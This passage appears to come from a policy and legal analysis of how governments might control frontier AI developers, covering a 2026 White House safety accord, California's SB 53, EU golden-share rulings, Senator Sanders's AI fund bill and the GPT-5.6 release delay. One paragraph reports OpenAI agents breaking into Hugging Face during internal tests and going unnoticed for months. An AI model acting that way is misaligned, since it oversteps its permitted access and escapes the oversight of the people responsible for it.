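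The accord leaves both of those conditions to the company. It does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Its four points do not give the government a right to read the auditor's findings or require a company to hold back a model that fails. The board committee could in principle hold back such a model, but its independence depends on who controls the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the committee's directors, and Elon Musk has the same power over most of SpaceX's board. The OpenAI Foundation already had a similar committee.

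Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but legally it is a policy undertaking in its weakest form, because any of the six companies can leave it by ceasing to follow it. Executives of Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

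The accord has some value. All six companies publicly accepted outside audits, so a company that drops them will have to explain itself to customers, journalists and Congress. The signatories also conceded that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into laws or regulations, which will make it harder for them to argue that such a law would be unworkable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu.

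#### The bill that Senator Cruz blocked on the same day

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

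Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, argued that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and also wanted federal standards to deal with the differing state laws. He was working with the Republican majority leader and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar, on his own bill about catastrophic risks.

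Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, so the outcome does not show how many senators support mandatory review. At least one Republican, Josh Hawley, called for mandatory testing that same day. Warner promised to keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senator Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor, argued that companies heading for the largest stock market listings in history would not regulate themselves if that would hurt their share price.

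The administration had already tried both voluntary review and binding controls that year. In early June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit models voluntarily for review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". That month, the government also imposed the export controls that made Anthropic remove public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department withdrew the controls completely at the end of June but reserved the right to reconsider. Unlike a voluntary accord, the controls bound Anthropic at once, but because they rested on official discretion, the department could also drop them within weeks without asking Congress.

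#### The deadlines of 3 December

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs, and agreed to a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the deadlines:

| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
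| December 2026 | To set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
| January 2027 | To adopt minimum standards for the controls, and to try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is keeping the accord |

These dates make the promises easier to check, since by New Year's Day anyone can ask a company for its auditor's name. But most of the promises are about setting things up, so a company could meet every deadline and still release an unsafe model. Stan points out that the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The companies also write the minimum standards themselves, and they promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA.

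### OpenAI's promises to two attorneys general

OpenAI's memoranda of October 2025 with the attorneys general of California and Delaware are firmer than the accord. The attorneys general can take OpenAI to court over a breach, for example if its directors let profit influence a safety decision. The Foundation's safety committee can also stop a release, while the accord's committees only oversee the controls and how problems are fixed. OpenAI also promised to remain in California.

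But the officials who can enforce these terms can also agree to relax them. Voters elect the attorney general in both states, and a later attorney general who cared more about keeping a large employer could consent to a change without asking the legislature.

The method would also be hard to use with other companies. OpenAI had to negotiate because it began as a charity and wanted to reorganise a business that the charity controlled. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX have never been charities, so charity law does not give attorneys general the same power over them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but it has no charitable parent whose assets a state must protect.

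### Duties already in state law

On 29 September 2025, a year before the White House accord, California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in Sanders's bill. Most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The act also protects employees who report serious dangers.

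| | White House accord | SB 53, as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | The six that signed | All developers above the thresholds |
| Outside audit | Yes, by an auditor the company chooses | No, though the framework must cover the use of outside evaluators |
| Independent board committee | Yes | No |
| Published safety framework | No | Yes |
| Reports of critical incidents to the state | No | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
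| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| How the duty ends | The company stops complying | California repeals it or Congress overrides it |

The companies promised more in the accord than California's SB 53 requires of them, at least on audits and boards. They may have found this easier because breaking the promise has no legal consequences. Companies cannot withdraw from SB 53, however. Neither the accord nor SB 53 gives a government the power to approve or veto a release, so neither is a control right in the way a golden share is.

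California's attorney general could nevertheless enforce part of the accord, because SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If OpenAI or Anthropic wrote the promise of an annual outside audit into its framework and then skipped the audit, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The company could remove the promise first, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious company might therefore keep the accord's promises out of its framework, so their inclusion is one sign of how seriously a company takes them.

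A fine of $1 million would not deter a developer from releasing a model it expected to earn billions, though the publicity might. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would allow fines of up to $1 million per day. According to Lau and colleagues, it would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to federal regulators. The act would make the accord's third promise a legal duty.

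For three years, the same draft would block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which could suspend much of SB 53. OpenAI has instead urged Congress to build on existing state measures, including an Illinois law that Anthropic also supports, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. The draft would probably not override OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general, because they rest on charity law, which does not specifically regulate AI models.

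## Legal challenges to state control rights

Companies rarely challenge control rights they have accepted. When a legislature imposes one without a company's consent, the company has a reason to sue, and courts can review whether the law complies with a constitution or a treaty. European governments have lost most of these cases, usually because the laws gave ministers too much discretion.

### The European test for golden shares

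The EU's treaties prohibit restrictions on the movement of capital among member states and between them and other countries. From 1998 the European Commission, which enforces the treaties, took a series of governments to the European Court of Justice over golden shares.

The court first asks whether a right could deter investors. Almost every control right could, even one that treats foreigners and nationals alike. Portugal argued that its special rights in the energy company GALP deterred nobody, because GALP had several foreign shareholders. The court answered that a potential deterrent was enough (Szabados, *Recent Golden Share Cases in the Jurisprudence of the Court of Justice*).

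The government then has to justify the restriction with a legitimate aim. If it relies on public security, it must point to a real and serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The right must also be proportionate, meaning it serves the aim and goes no further than necessary. If investors or companies need prior permission, the government must base its decisions on objective criteria that they can know beforehand, and anyone affected must be able to go to court.

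On 4 June 2002 the European Court of Justice upheld Belgium's golden shares and struck down France's. Belgium had one in the gas company Distrigaz and another in SNTC, which owned pipelines. Each company had to notify the energy minister before it sold, pledged or changed the use of its strategic assets, and the minister had 21 days to object. Two non-voting government representatives sat on each board and had four working days after a board decision to ask the minister to annul it for conflicting with energy policy. The request suspended the decision, which became final unless the minister annulled it within eight working days.

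In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the European Court of Justice upheld Belgium's scheme because companies did not need prior permission, the minister had to act within strict deadlines, and the power covered only strategic assets and related decisions. The minister also had to give reasons, which a court could review.

France held a golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine. Investors needed the economy minister's approval before they passed 10%, 20% or a third of Elf's shares or votes. The minister could also oppose the sale of majority stakes in four subsidiaries. France argued that in a crisis it might have to requisition Elf's foreign oil reserves, and could do so only if the head office stayed in France. In *Commission v France* (2002), the European Court of Justice accepted the aim of securing oil supplies but rejected both powers. The decree that created them mentioned only "the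 national interest", so investors could not tell when the minister would refuse.

The French and Belgian texts were more alike than the outcomes suggest. Both referred to the national interest, though Belgium's decrees did so only for the energy sector. France's power over the four subsidiaries, like Belgium's powers, was a right to object to the sale of listed assets. Belgium's duty to give reasons seems to have helped it, but the judges took that duty from the government's own statements, which the Commission had not disputed. A legislature would be safer writing the duty into the act.

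The court's preference for objections over prior approval would make it harder for governments to control AI companies. Belgium told the court that notifying the minister did not suspend a transaction. Under such a rule, a developer could send its model weights abroad before the minister objected. A European government would therefore need to require permission in advance and argue that an objection after the transfer would be useless. It would have a reasonable case if the act listed grounds for refusal, such as a recipient that fails a set security standard. A power to refuse "in the interests of safety" would probably fail, as the power over Elf did.

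Setting an expiry date does not make a vague control power lawful. In 2003 the European Court of Justice struck down a Spanish law that required state approval for mergers, asset sales and other major decisions at privatised companies, although the law was to last only ten years. According to the court's press release, *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules* (2003), Spain could not claim a legitimate aim for controlling its tobacco company and a commercial bank, because neither provided a public service. Spain did have a legitimate aim for oil, electricity and telephones, but the law gave officials too much discretion.

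### BAA and Volkswagen

The articles of the airport operator BAA, not a statute, set out Britain's powers over the company. They required the minister's consent for the sale of an airport and limited each investor to 15% of the votes. Britain argued that these provisions were a matter of private company law, which lets any company issue shares with different rights, and offered no public-interest justification.

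Britain lost the case in May 2003. The European Court of Justice's full judgment, published in German as *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Vereinigtes Königreich Grossbritannien und Nordirland* (2003), notes that the Airports Act 1986 required the minister to approve BAA's articles. The restrictions therefore came from the state's use of public power, not from the normal operation of company law. Britain took a risk by not defending them on public-interest grounds, since it could at least have argued that they served safe and continuous air transport.

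The government redeemed its share that October, but BAA's articles still contained the restrictions. The Commission sent a formal notice in January 2004, and BAA's shareholders deleted the restrictions in July, according to *Vrij verkeer van kapitaal*, a Commission announcement. Two years later, the Spanish construction company Ferrovial led a takeover of BAA that the 15% limit would have prevented.

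The court went further in 2006, when it ruled against Dutch special shares in the telecoms company KPN and the postal company TPG. These shares were also set out in company articles, but the state had decided to create them when it privatised the companies. A government therefore cannot avoid EU law just by keeping a right out of statute. The outcome might be different if a frontier developer that was never state-owned freely granted the government a veto, but a court would probably ask whether officials had used licences or subsidies to get it. Britain has since left the EU, so these rulings do not restrict its newer special share in Royal Mail.

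Germany did write its rights into a statute. The Volkswagen law of 1960 rested on an agreement made the year before between the federal government and the state of Lower Saxony, according to the European Commission (2004). Each government held 20% of the carmaker when the law passed. The law contained three unusual rules:

- No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes.
- Important resolutions needed 80% of the votes instead of the usual 75%, so a holder of 20% could block them.
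- Each government could appoint two members of the supervisory board for as long as it owned any shares.

In 2007 the European Court of Justice ruled against Germany's Volkswagen Law, which capped shareholders' voting rights, lowered the threshold for blocking resolutions, and gave the federal government and Lower Saxony seats on the supervisory board. Germany could not treat these rules as private arrangements, because only the federal legislature could amend them. The court found that the voting cap and the lower blocking threshold together gave the two governments more influence than their investment would normally buy, as did the board seats. Germany said that the rules protected workers, jobs and small shareholders, but according to the court's press release *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (2007), Germany failed to explain why any of these aims required them.

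Germany repealed the cap and the appointment right but kept the 20% blocking threshold. The Commission sued again and asked for a fine of €282,725 for each further day of delay. It also asked for about €31,115 for each day since the first ruling, which would have come to roughly €68 million by October 2013. The court refused because in 2007 it had ruled against the blocking threshold only in combination with the cap, so Lower Saxony, which still held about 20%, kept its veto.

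Volkswagen's articles also contained the lower threshold, and Szabados notes that Germany had moved the appointment right into them as well. The Commission's complaint about the articles failed on procedural grounds because the first case had concerned only the statute (the European Court of Justice's press release *La Cour de justice rejette le recours formé par la Commission* (2013)). A government that loses a statutory right may therefore keep much of its influence through the company's articles and an ordinary shareholding, although the ruling does not amount to approval of Volkswagen's articles.

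### Investment screening as a replacement

Italy replaced its golden shares with a broader power. The old rules let ministers oppose purchases of 5% or more of the votes in certain strategic companies, and veto mergers, dissolutions and moves of the headquarters abroad. The court ruled against these powers in 2009. Advocate General Ruiz-Jarabo Colomer, who advised the court in the case, had suggested that Italy could have kept a blocking minority instead, paying for its influence like any other shareholder.

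In 2012 Italy adopted a law giving the government a "golden power" over companies with strategic assets in specified sectors, which now include AI. The government can use this power even if the state has never owned any part of the company. Companies must notify the government of certain transactions and decisions, and the government can block them or impose conditions within set deadlines. Other European countries have built similar systems for foreign investment, and a 2019 EU regulation lists AI among the technologies that governments may consider when screening such investment.

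Screening is easier to defend than a golden share because it applies the same rules to a whole sector, but it must pass much the same test. In *Xella* (2023), Hungary had blocked a Hungarian company with a Bermudan parent from buying a quarry. The court ruled that a local supply of gravel, sand and clay was not a fundamental interest of society. The security of a powerful AI model's weights has a much stronger claim to be one.

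Szabados notes that the court examines some vetoes under the free movement of capital, which protects investors from anywhere, and others under the freedom of establishment, which protects only EU citizens and companies. If the freedom of establishment applies, a government can keep a veto against American or Chinese buyers that it could not use against German ones. Szabados warns that outsiders can get around this by setting up a company inside the EU. The buyer in *Xella* belonged to a Bermudan group but won because it was itself an EU company.

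A government can also use a sector-wide power beyond its purpose. In April 2025 Italy used its golden power to set conditions on UniCredit's proposed takeover of Banco BPM, though both banks are Italian. An Italian court annulled some of the conditions in July, and UniCredit withdrew its bid later that month. The ruling came too late to save the deal, so the right to sue did not remove the government's bargaining power.

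### Three objections to taking half of each AI company

The United States has no general rule against restricting investment, so a company challenging state control rights would have to rely mainly on the Constitution. Senator Sanders's bill would provoke a constitutional challenge because it would give a public fund half of each large AI company without payment.

#### A taking without compensation

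The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a raisin price-support scheme that required growers to set aside 47% of their crop for the government in one season. The Court found a taking even though the growers were entitled to a share of any profit from the crop's sale. A government demand for 50% of a company's shares looks similar.

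Supporters' best reply is that the transfer is a tax. All taxes take property without compensation, and the Court has repeatedly said that taxes are not takings. In 1916 it left an exception for a tax so arbitrary that it amounts to confiscation, but a high rate alone has not been enough to trigger it. The top federal estate tax rate was 77% for more than 30 years.

If the reply failed, the government would owe the market value of what it took. Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, about as much as the federal government spends in a year, so the bill could not work as a source of revenue.

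Shareholders might struggle to bring the case themselves. In 2008 the government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in return for a rescue loan. A trial judge held in 2015 that the law had not allowed officials to demand shares, but awarded the shareholders nothing because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court then dismissed their claim because it belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue. An AI company would have more reason to sue than AIG did, but it would be wise to sue before the transfer, since the fund could afterwards use its half of the votes to replace directors who supported the lawsuit.

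#### Whether a levy in shares is a tax

Calling the transfer a tax creates another difficulty. Under the Constitution, Congress must divide direct taxes other than income taxes, such as taxes on owning property, among the states by population. A tax on AI companies could not meet this condition in practice, because a few states have most of the companies.

The bill's defenders could call it an excise, a tax on an activity, which Congress need not divide among the states by population. The activity would be running a large AI business, and the shares would only determine how much the company owes. The Court accepted a similar argument in 1911, when it upheld a 1% tax on corporate income as an excise on doing business as a corporation. But in *Moore v. United States* (2024), which upheld a tax on undistributed foreign profits, the majority expressly avoided ruling on taxes on wealth. Four justices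 suggested that Congress can tax gains as income only after someone has realised them. Today's Court might therefore treat the levy as a direct tax.

The fund's votes make the tax argument harder, because an ordinary tax does not put the collector's representatives on the taxpayer's board. A regulatory aim is easier to defend, since the Court has upheld taxes that Congress designed to change behaviour, and Avi-Yonah considers regulation the main reason to have a corporate tax. Congress could reduce the risk by taking non-voting shares under its taxing power and using its commerce power to create a safety veto in a separate act. The veto could then survive if a court struck down the tax. It would also be less exposed to a takings claim, because courts usually judge a regulation by its economic effect and by what investors could reasonably expect.

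#### Interference with state company law

American companies are formed under state law, which normally governs how many shares they may issue and who elects their directors. Sanders's bill would override both state law and the companies' charters. This conflict is the weakest of the objections, because valid federal law prevails over state law.

Congress has changed the internal affairs of companies before. Since 2002 it has required listed companies to have independent audit committees. In 1935 it ordered large electricity groups to break up, and the Supreme Court upheld that act in 1946. The owners of those groups kept the value of the pieces, however, so the case supports Sanders on federal power but not on compensation. Congress cannot order state officials to run a federal programme, so the proposed act would have to impose its duties on the companies rather than on Delaware's company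 registry.

### Can the holder of the shares be independent of the president?

Sanders announced his bill four weeks before the Supreme Court changed the law on independent agencies. Under the bill, the president could dismiss the fund's commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, had the same protection when Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025. He told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, without alleging any of the three grounds.

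In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal violated the separation of powers. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The Court overruled what remained of a 1935 decision that had upheld the protection.

A court would probably find that Sanders's AI commission would exercise executive power, although the justices declined to define the term fully. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) quotes the Court's view that an agency exercises executive power when it "'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties". The commission would have to use its votes to promote public safety and other goals set by Congress, in companies that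 had not agreed to have it as a shareholder. It might argue that this is not executive power because it would vote shares as a private investor does, whereas the FTC makes rules, decides cases and sues companies.

Federal Reserve governors kept their protection against removal without cause. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, Chief Justice Roberts cited the Founders' belief that politics should not interfere with monetary policy, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). Trump claimed he had cause to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, but his administration had not let her argue her case, as Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

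Supporters of an independent AI fund could cite the history behind this exception, but the analogy is weak. In 2025 the Court had called the Federal Reserve a "quasi-private entity" in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads*. The federal government owned a fifth of the shares in each of those banks, so public shareholding has an old precedent. But the Court's reason for the exception concerned money and banking. Justice Sotomayor's dissent objected that the majority had not explained why only monetary policy deserved an exception.

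Congress can still make it harder for a president to use the fund. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members for a decision) and supermajority votes. Sanders's bill allows at most four of the seven commissioners to come from one party, so a five-vote requirement would need at least one vote from outside that party. The president could respond by dismissing the three commissioners from outside the party, which would leave too few members to decide anything. The effect of those dismissals would depend on the decision being considered.

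| Decision | If too few commissioners remain | Effect on state control |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the fund's shares | No sale | The stake survives |
| Voting at a shareholders' meeting | Nobody casts the fund's votes | Private shareholders decide |
| Consenting to a transaction under a golden share | The company must wait | The veto stays but blocks harmless deals too |

A quorum therefore protects the state's property better than it protects public safety. It works best for a right that lasts until someone gives it up, which describes a golden share better than ordinary votes.

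Congress also risks creating a power that it cannot easily take back. Justice Gorsuch noted in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto a bill to shrink the agencies he now controls, so Congress might need two-thirds of each house to pass one. Congress could face the same problem if it gave an AI commission strong powers and a court then removed the commission's independence. The statute could provide that the powers lapse or shrink if that happens.

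The government could also put its shares in an independent trust. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York did this with the government's stake in AIG from 2009 to 2011, using three independent trustees. It is unclear whether such trustees could resist a president after *Slaughter*. If they voted federal shares for public purposes, a court might treat them as officials. If Congress instead gave the shares outright to a private body, the president could not dismiss its members, but companies could object that private people were exercising government power.

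### Claims by foreign shareholders

Foreign investors in an AI company may be able to take a government to international arbitration, an option American shareholders lack. Many investment treaties and some trade agreements allow this if the government expropriates their investment or treats them unfairly. Arbitrators normally award money rather than cancel the law.

Whether a foreign investor can bring an arbitration claim depends on its nationality. The United States has no treaty with Japan that allows such claims, so SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, could not bring one as a Japanese company. The US trade agreement with Singapore allows them, which might help GIC, a Singaporean state fund that has invested in Anthropic. Under that agreement, the two countries' tax authorities can block a claim that a tax is an expropriation if they agree that it is not. Singapore's tax authority would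 have little reason to agree if the country's own state fund had lost half its shares.

A government also cannot defeat a treaty claim just by calling a measure a tax. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay more than $50 billion to the former majority owners of the oil company Yukos, because the government had used tax demands to bankrupt the company and take its assets. Sanders's levy would be much easier to defend, since it would apply under published rules to every company above a threshold.

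Investors can bring these claims even if the control right is not in statute, because the treaties also cover contracts and executive decisions. Poland sold 30% of its largest insurer, PZU, to the Dutch company Eureko and a Polish bank in 1999, and later agreed to let Eureko gain a majority, but a new government decided to keep control. Arbitrators ruled in 2005 that Poland had broken its investment treaty with the Netherlands, and Poland and Eureko settled in 2009. A government that may want a veto over an AI developer should therefore avoid promising foreign investors that it will never seek one. Investors who buy after a veto exists can factor it into the price, but the frontier developers already have many foreign shareholders who bought when there was no veto.

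## Which AI safety decisions these rights can reach, and how they can be misused

A control right can hold up in court and still not cover the decision that creates the danger. Governments designed most existing golden shares for companies such as steelmakers, airports and arms firms, so they cover asset sales, headquarters moves and charter changes. A frontier AI developer can take serious risks without selling assets or moving its headquarters.

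The table below assumes that the government has drafted its golden share for an AI developer and that its minimum stake carries ordinary votes.

| Decision | Golden share | Minimum stake | Ownership cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Can stop it, if listed | Only with a majority on the board | No |
| Using a new model inside the company | Can stop it, if listed and if the government finds out | Only with a majority on the board | No |
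| Releasing a model | Can stop it, if listed, but cannot recall a model already out | Only with a majority on the board | No |
| Securing the weights | Can stop cuts to security, but cannot order improvements | Only with a majority on the board | No |
| Transferring the weights abroad | Can stop it, if the company must ask first | Only with a majority on the board | Only by keeping out a foreign owner who would want them |
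| Selling the company | Yes | Yes, with more than half the votes | Yes, if the buyer would exceed the limit |
| Moving the company abroad | Yes | The legal move, with more than half the votes; staff and computers, only through the board | No |
| Dissolving a safety committee | Can stop it, if listed | A blocking minority is enough if the charter protects the committee | No |

An ownership cap limits who may own the developer and has almost no effect on what the developer does. The reach of a minimum stake depends on its size: with 51% of the votes, the state can usually elect the board and through it control every decision in the table, while with 5% it has a small say in a merger and none in decisions about models. Only a golden share can reach most of these decisions without the state buying half the company, provided its drafters anticipated them.

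Government control rights could easily fail to cover a company's internal use of its AI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were running in internal training and security tests. A veto over releases would therefore not have applied. A veto over internal use might not have helped either, because OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand it until an audit in July, and a minister would have known even less than they did.

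Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people can control an AI system only if they have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to stop it. A golden share gives the government the authority, but it has to get the information from inspectors, reporting duties or auditors, and hire people who can understand it. The September accord promises auditors but gives the government no right to their findings. Even with good information, a release follows perhaps hundreds of other decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor, and a list of reserved matters could not sensibly include them all.

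A government cannot use a veto to order safety work. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January at the earliest, and had moved technical resources to security and monitoring. Its internal checks had found more than 18,000 security problems that needed attention, according to Fraza's *Anthropic відклала запуск нової моделі ШІ через питання безпеки* (2026). A government with a golden share could have imposed the delay, but only the company could have fixed the problems. A minister could refuse consent to the training run until the company had fixed them, but this would work only while the company wanted that consent, and only if someone in the ministry could tell whether the repairs were good enough.

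U.S. Senator Sanders's bill addresses moves abroad only through tax. If an AI company's shareholders end up owning more than half of a new foreign parent company, the bill would treat that parent as American for tax purposes, unless the group does substantial business in its new home country. This would remove one reason to leave but would not stop a company from moving its model weights abroad.

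### The GPT-5.6 delay

In June 2026 the US government delayed the release of OpenAI's frontier model GPT-5.6 without owning any of the company. OpenAI had shown officials its plans for the model before the launch. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to release the model in stages, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned its chief executive, Sam Altman, not to launch without approval, according to Tom's Hardware. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 government-approved organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

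DW reported that the White House cleared the full launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after its exchanges with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). The government therefore obtained a 13-day delay and some changes, more than a 5% shareholding would have entitled it to.

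Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described the limited launch as voluntary, in contrast to the order that had forced Anthropic to take two models offline that month. OpenAI was not entirely free to refuse, because it had just seen what officials could do to a developer that disagreed with them. But fear only partly explains its decision, since a source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models (Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026)). Altman told employees that this arrangement was not the company's "preferred long term model" for releases.

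The arrangement was fast and reached the decision that mattered. But it was the weakest kind of policy undertaking, because the June executive order asked only for voluntary early access. OpenAI had no duty to wait, and a later administration would not have to ask for early access. Officials decided case by case which customers could use the model first, and a less scrupulous official could use that power to reward political allies.

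### Regulating a company the government partly owns

A stake in OpenAI would give the government a vested interest when it decided whether to limit an OpenAI release, as Axios pointed out. News of a possible 5% stake came six days after GPT-5.6 was delayed, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The delay did not give Altman the idea, since he first suggested a government stake in early 2025.

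If a safety delay cut OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion by 2%, a government with a 5% stake would lose about $850 million on paper. With the 50% stake proposed in Sanders's bill, it would lose about $8.5 billion. The government already has some financial interest in OpenAI's success because it collects corporate income tax. Lost tax revenue appears slowly and nobody can trace it to one decision, but a listed company's share price can fall within minutes of an announcement.

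Senator King's objection was about regulation, while other senators who spoke to Chalfant worried about government contracts. Tim Kaine said that when the Pentagon owns part of a company, its competitors expect officials to "put their thumb on the scale" for that company. Mike Rounds feared that the government would be tied to one company when a better one came along. Altman's proposal that every leading developer give up the same percentage would reduce both of these problems but worsen the one King raised, because the government would profit from the growth of the whole industry it regulates.

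In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) compare the plan with Norway's oil holdings. They argue that the Norwegian wealth fund's shares in oil companies do not seem to have made those companies greener, and that the government's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. They expect managers of an AI fund to support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

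The comparison is worrying, but it counts against taxes as well as shareholdings. Norway gets most of its oil revenue from taxes and its direct interests in oil fields, not from dividends. Sanders and Schneier want to tax AI companies instead of taking their shares, but a government that came to rely on an AI tax could be just as reluctant to slow the industry down. To influence the companies, they propose publicly built models that private ones would have to match, and cite Apertus, a Swiss model. A public competitor might push companies to be more open, but it could not stop a dangerous release. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulations to public ownership.

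Senator Sanders replies that a stake gives the public a voice. In a passage that Sanders and Schneier quote, he argues that votes and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". That is true of his own bill, under which the fund's directors could put public safety ahead of profit without being sued, but the Intel deal shows that a stake does not always give the government that power.

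Someone who cares mainly about safety should prefer a veto with no financial stake, like the one at US Steel. Sanders's bill would give the government a strong say in company decisions and a claim to half of each company's value, and it would let Congress make regular payments to the public from the fund. Voters used to those payments might resent a commissioner who voted for a pause. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* adds that companies could use the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep new competitors out.

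### Why Sanders's bill might bar a joint slowdown

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the leaders of the largest AI laboratories said publicly in September 2026 that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A laboratory that pauses by itself may fall behind its rivals without making anyone safer. A public fund with half the votes in every American laboratory could, in principle, slow them all at once.

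The bill seems to forbid the commission from using its votes to delay training at several competing AI companies. Under the U.S. Senate text, the commission may not use its votes in such companies in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. If the commission used its votes at OpenAI, Anthropic and the separated Google DeepMind to postpone each company's next training run by six months, it would be coordinating how they compete, because they compete largely by releasing better models sooner. A good motive would be no defence, because the clause covers effects. The bill makes no exception for public safety, although public safety is one of the commission's five goals.

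The commission could argue that "competitive conduct", which the bill does not define, means only things like prices and customers. It could also argue that the clause restricts only the votes attached to its shares, not those its representatives cast as directors. The second argument fits the text better. But it would also mean that the clause doesn't cover price-fixing by those directors, so a court might reject it even though antitrust law would still apply.

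American Action Forum worries about the opposite, that the clause will not prevent enough coordination. All the government's directors would have to promote the same goals, so they would tend to vote alike without being told to, and it is unclear how anyone could enforce the ban. The think tank points to section 8 of the Clayton Act, which forbids one person to be a director of two competing companies. Both criticisms could be right, because a public decision to slow every laboratory would be much easier to challenge under the clause than similar votes by like-minded directors, even if the effect were the same.

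Congress could fix this by allowing a joint delay for safety reasons if the commission announces it and it expires after a set time. Congress could also order a pause by law, which doesn't require the government to own shares. Neither would bind developers in China. According to Fraza, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American models are usually no more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-month joint delay could use up half of that lead or more.

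### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government may also use its power over a developer to remove safeguards. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department had always barred the use of its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to run autonomous weapons, and it thought lawmakers had not foreseen what AI makes possible in surveillance when they wrote existing law.

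Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's executives on 24 February 2026 and told them that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave them three days to agree and said that otherwise the department would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these threats contradicted each other, because they treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

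Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic challenged the department's actions in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair procedure. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any comparable AI model. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

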